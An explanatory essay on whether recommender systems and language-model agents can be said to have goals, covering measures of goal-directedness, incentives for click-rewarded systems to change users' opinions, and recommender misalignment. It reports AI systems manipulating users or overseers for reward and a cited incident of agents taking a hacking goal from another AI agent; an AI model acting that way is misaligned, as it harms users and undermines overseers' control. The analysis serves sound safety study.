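The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test for whether a system has a goal is whether it helps to take the *intentional stance*, which means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Physics predicts the curve of a falling stone, but "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below this temperature" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which can choose strong moves without looking ahead. A mechanical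 description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

As with the AlphaGo network, a viewer who knows nothing about a ranking system's parameters can still predict that it will show videos people tend to click on. But the viewer will often predict much the same list whether they assume the system wants clicks, watch time or satisfied viewers, so treating the system as having a goal can be useful without revealing which goal to attribute to it.

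Orseau and colleagues turn the idea into a calculation. They compare descriptions of the system as an agent that pursues some goal, with occasional mistakes, against descriptions of it as a device that follows a rule. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

If the observed behaviour has a probability of 3% under the agent descriptions and 1% under the device descriptions, the probability that the system is an agent is 75%. This figure depends on what the observer knows. An engineer who has the scoring formula has a good device description, so may reach a lower figure than a viewer would.

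Philosophers disagree about whether a useful description is also a true one. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if it is useful to attribute agency to AI systems, that is at least good evidence that they really are agents.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that behaviour can look purposeful by accident, and therefore defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects and it knew this. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

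The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice, and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns of the change and switches sides is an agent by this definition.

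Whether a machine counts as an agent often depends on whether one includes the process that made it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process counts as an agent but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it can no longer adapt.

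Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list four features that increase it:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if someone had designed or trained it for a measurable objective.
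- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions over a long period.

A search engine has less agency than a system that writes a whole literature review, because the person searching still has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the text.

These requirements are modest. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts the definition by Kenton and colleagues, notes that AI researchers generally require less of an agent than people who study human behaviour do. A stricter account by the AI researcher Richard Ngo also requires self-awareness and planning, and no published ranking system comes close to having both.

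### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal. The predictions allow for imperfect pursuit, using the formula that Carroll and colleagues applied to their simulated users:

P(choice) ∝ e^(β × expected value of the choice)

A larger β means more reliable pursuit of the goal, and the measure uses whichever β fits best:

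goal-directedness = average log P(actual choice) − average log P under random guessing

If a mouse with two options goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the first term is −0.50 and the second is −0.69, so it scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always runs away from it, because such consistent behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

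The same system can score differently for different goals. Suppose a recommender repeatedly chooses between two posts, one of which always gets more clicks by the same margin. If it picks that post 95% of the time, it scores 0.49 for pursuing clicks. If it also picks the more partisan post half the time, whatever the situation, it scores zero for making people more partisan.

MacDermott and colleagues mention content recommenders as a case where someone might suspect influence on users' preferences without knowing its direction. In such cases, their method can search over many possible goals. They also prove a result that has an implication for slow effects. If today's posts can affect next month's clicks only through the user's state of mind tomorrow, a system that pursues those clicks must look at least as goal-directed towards that state of mind as towards the clicks. An investigator would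 therefore not have to wait a month for evidence.

In practice only the company could run the test, since it requires trying different policies on the same users. The result also depends on what the investigator measures, and a low score can mean that they chose the wrong thing. Any system without randomness can get the maximum score for pursuing its own outputs, so a ranker would look perfectly goal-directed towards producing its own lists.

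Behaviour can be misleading in other ways. A system may fail at a goal because it lacks the ability, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully language models use the abilities they have. Most didn't fully use their abilities on some tasks, especially in gathering information. A system might also behave well for reasons that aren't evident from its behaviour.

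In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also looked inside the model. They had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cross small mazes one step at a time, and trained *probes*, small models that try to recover information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the map. Its activity held more information about the map and the longer plans before it reasoned in text, and more about the next move afterwards.

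Researchers could use similar probes to check whether a recommender's network predicts how a viewer's tastes will change. Finding such a prediction would be evidence that the network could select videos for that effect. They would learn less from not finding one, because a policy trained on long-term reward can favour videos that change people without representing the change separately.

### Why rewarding clicks rewards changing opinions

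A system's design can also reveal what its reward encourages, whatever the system has actually learned. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse this with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect what the system chooses, what those choices affect and what earns the reward. In one of their examples, a recommender shows a user posts and gets a reward for clicks. It can earn clicks by two paths:

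posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

An *instrumental control incentive* is a reason to influence something as a means to the reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the system's choice, through that thing, to the reward. The user's opinions are on such a path, so the diagram allows an incentive to influence them.

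Suppose a system can show a user either 100 cooking posts or 100 angry political posts. The user would click on 30 of the cooking posts, which don't affect their opinions. They would click on 20 of the political posts if their opinions stayed the same, but reading the posts makes them angrier, so they click on 35. A system that maximises clicks would show the political posts, and it would do so only because they change the user's opinions.

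Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks instead. A separately trained model estimates how many posts the user would click on with their original opinions. The paths become

posts → predicted clicks

posts → user's opinions

The second path no longer leads to the reward, so changing the user's opinions does not increase it. The cooking posts score higher, 30 to 20. Choosing posts that suit the user still increases the reward, because the predicted clicks depend on the posts.

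The redesign removes the incentive to influence users' tastes, but recommendations could still change them. Cooking posts, for example, might still turn someone into a keen cook. The redesign also has a drawback: someone who has since come to love jazz would keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes until engineers updated the model.

The prediction must also be about the original user. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it individually. Engineers commonly use ordinary click logs instead, and Kenton and colleagues show what can go wrong when they do. The people in those logs had already seen other posts, so their clicks reflect earlier recommendations. The model might then predict 35 clicks for the political posts, and the system would choose them again. If people began to react differently to angry posts,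 the logs would change, then the predictions, and then the recommendations. The system would be adapting to how its recommendations influence people, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a sign of goal-directed influence.

Deployed recommenders generally don't meet this condition. Their models take the viewer's recent history as input, so they predict the behaviour of someone whom earlier recommendations may already have changed. A short horizon still gives some protection, because most of a post's effect on opinions comes too late to affect the reward.

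A diagram can't show how strong an incentive is or whether training will produce a system that exploits it. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system needs both the ability to influence something and a motive to do so.

### Four ranking systems compared

Two hypothetical changes help to separate the cases. In the first, viewers stop clicking on gossip clips. In the second, they still click on them but then close the app.

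| System | Range of actions | Horizon | Model of consequences | Response to the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click predictor with sorted outputs | The order of a few hundred candidates | The next response | The chance of a click on each item | Retraining detects lost clicks but not departures |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | A video or a slate | Usually hours to days | The total reward that tends to follow each choice | Retraining detects both if the lost viewing falls within the horizon |
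| Recommender built on a language model | Any video it can name by its ID | Usually one click or one video's reward | The probability of each ID, sometimes with a reward model | Retraining detects lost clicks, and departures only if the reward includes them |
| Platform with engineers and A/B tests | Models, weights, rules and the app itself | Weeks to years | Experiments and the judgement of staff | Staff can notice either change and redesign the system |

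The click predictor is the weakest case for agency. Its prediction rule changes only with retraining, and even then only in limited ways. If a redesign of the app made the bottom of the list the most prominent place, the model would learn the new click rates, but the sorting program would still put the best video at the top until an engineer rewrote it. The system directly affects what people see, since no one checks each list, but it does almost no long-term planning.

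The case that a ranking system has a goal is stronger when it is trained by reinforcement learning, because training raises the probability of choices that led to more reward later. Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had all deployed such recommenders by 2023. The distinction Kenton and colleagues draw between the training process and the finished policy is hard to maintain when training never stops, as with YouTube's Learned Ranking Function. If viewers began to leave after gossip clips, the system in use would probably rank those clips lower within days, without anyone deciding to change the ranking.

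A language model inside a recommender is less like an agent than it sounds. Chan and colleagues point out that models trained only to predict the next token can carry out tasks with many steps when other software lets them use websites and programs. PLUM's language model isn't connected to such software. It can only suggest videos, and it selects the most probable ones rather than those with the best consequences.

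The **whole platform** passes every one of these tests. Its staff can change what the models predict, how much each prediction counts and what the app looks like, and they do so because of the results they expect. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual process. Staff identify a problem such as clickbait, then find a way to detect it, typically by training a model on examples that people have labelled. They can then use that model as an extra training objective, as a launch metric, or to move or remove items just before users see them.

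A platform is also the only one of the four systems that can reconsider its own objective, as YouTube did when it moved from clicks to watch time and later to surveys. But its staff may disagree about what the objective should be, as Facebook's did.

### Agents that choose their own steps

A ranking system answers each request with a list, and the user decides what to do with it. The language-model agents of 2026 receive a task, such as repairing a program, and choose each step themselves. The task would often take a skilled person hours or days. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls such systems agentic because they can operate independently in pursuit of a goal.

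Researchers often compare agents by their *time horizon*, the difficulty of tasks they complete about half the time, usually measured by how long a skilled person would take. This differs from the horizon of a recommender's reward. A recommender that earns a reward when someone returns within a week still makes only one kind of choice, and it can't write a program, open a website or ask a question along the way.

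Agents can also adapt without retraining, as one of the maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues shows. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. Its behaviour changed with the effect of fetching the key, although its parameters stayed the same. The model therefore comes close to meeting Kenton and colleagues' definition without further training, which a ranking policy generally can't do.

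The model still made mistakes. When there was no door, 75% of them were moves towards the useless key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

The most important difference may be where the goal comes from. Engineers set a recommender's objective through its labels, reward and scoring formula, whereas an agent can adopt a new goal from something it reads. *Math for AI safety* cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They got this goal from another AI agent, not a person. If the same instruction appeared in a video's title, a click predictor could use the words only to predict how viewers would respond.

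A system with less agency can still have as much influence. A recommender choosing among a few hundred options can affect a billion people every day, and Chan and colleagues warn that many low-stakes decisions can add up to harm that is slow to appear and hard to undo.

### Are recommenders an early case of misalignment?

An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues or promotes something other than what people want from it. Russell presents social media as an existing example. Stray and colleagues describe a "recommender alignment problem", the problem of making recommendations serve the goals of users, designers and society. They call clickbait one of the earliest recognised cases.

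Stray and colleagues argue that companies correct such problems too slowly and one at a time. A correction can also cause a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, switching from optimising clicks to optimising time in the app can reduce clickbait but encourage compulsive use. Staff tend to notice the problems that affect people like themselves. Stray and colleagues would rather involve users in the design, and ask them to look back over a month of recommendations and judge whether these matched their goals.

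Everitt and colleagues see a connection with more advanced AI, which Russell has suggested might manipulate the people who oversee it to obtain reward. In a diagram, the overseer would be in the same place as the user's opinions, between the system's actions and its reward.

Part of this argument holds even if a recommender has no goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways for training to go wrong. In *outer* misalignment, the training objective differs from what the programmers intended. In *inner* misalignment, the trained network uses its own search to pursue an objective that differs from the training objective. Clickbait resembles outer misalignment, because the models predicted clicks accurately and the mistake was to rank by clicks. Recommenders provide many examples of badly chosen objectives, but so far no good evidence of inner misalignment.

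A click model is trained to predict clicks, not to cause them, so critics object to saying that ranking systems have goals. The objection is a good one when applied to the model alone. It is weaker for the complete system, which uses the predictions to choose what people see, and weaker still when training rewards the results of those choices.

Another objection is political. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that AI systems are tools whose purposes come from outside. If the companies that make or operate these systems don't like the results, they change the systems. Describing the systems as independent agents therefore "only diverts from the actually responsible organizations". Much of the evidence about recommenders supports this. X's staff decided how much a reply should count, and Facebook's leaders decided whether to keep rewarding long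 chains of reshares.

Chan and colleagues agree that companies are responsible, but don't think this rules out algorithms having agency. An employer can be liable for harm that an employee causes, even though the employee chose how to act. Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to challenge the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. A company can be responsible for outcomes it didn't fully control. For example, X is responsible for promoting ragebait even if nobody there wanted angry replies.

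The choice of words also affects where people look for a solution. If changing users' opinions increases a system's reward, engineers can redesign the reward, as Everitt and colleagues propose. But if managers keep a metric after staff have warned them about its effects, changing the model's incentives won't help, because it is the company's goal that needs to change.
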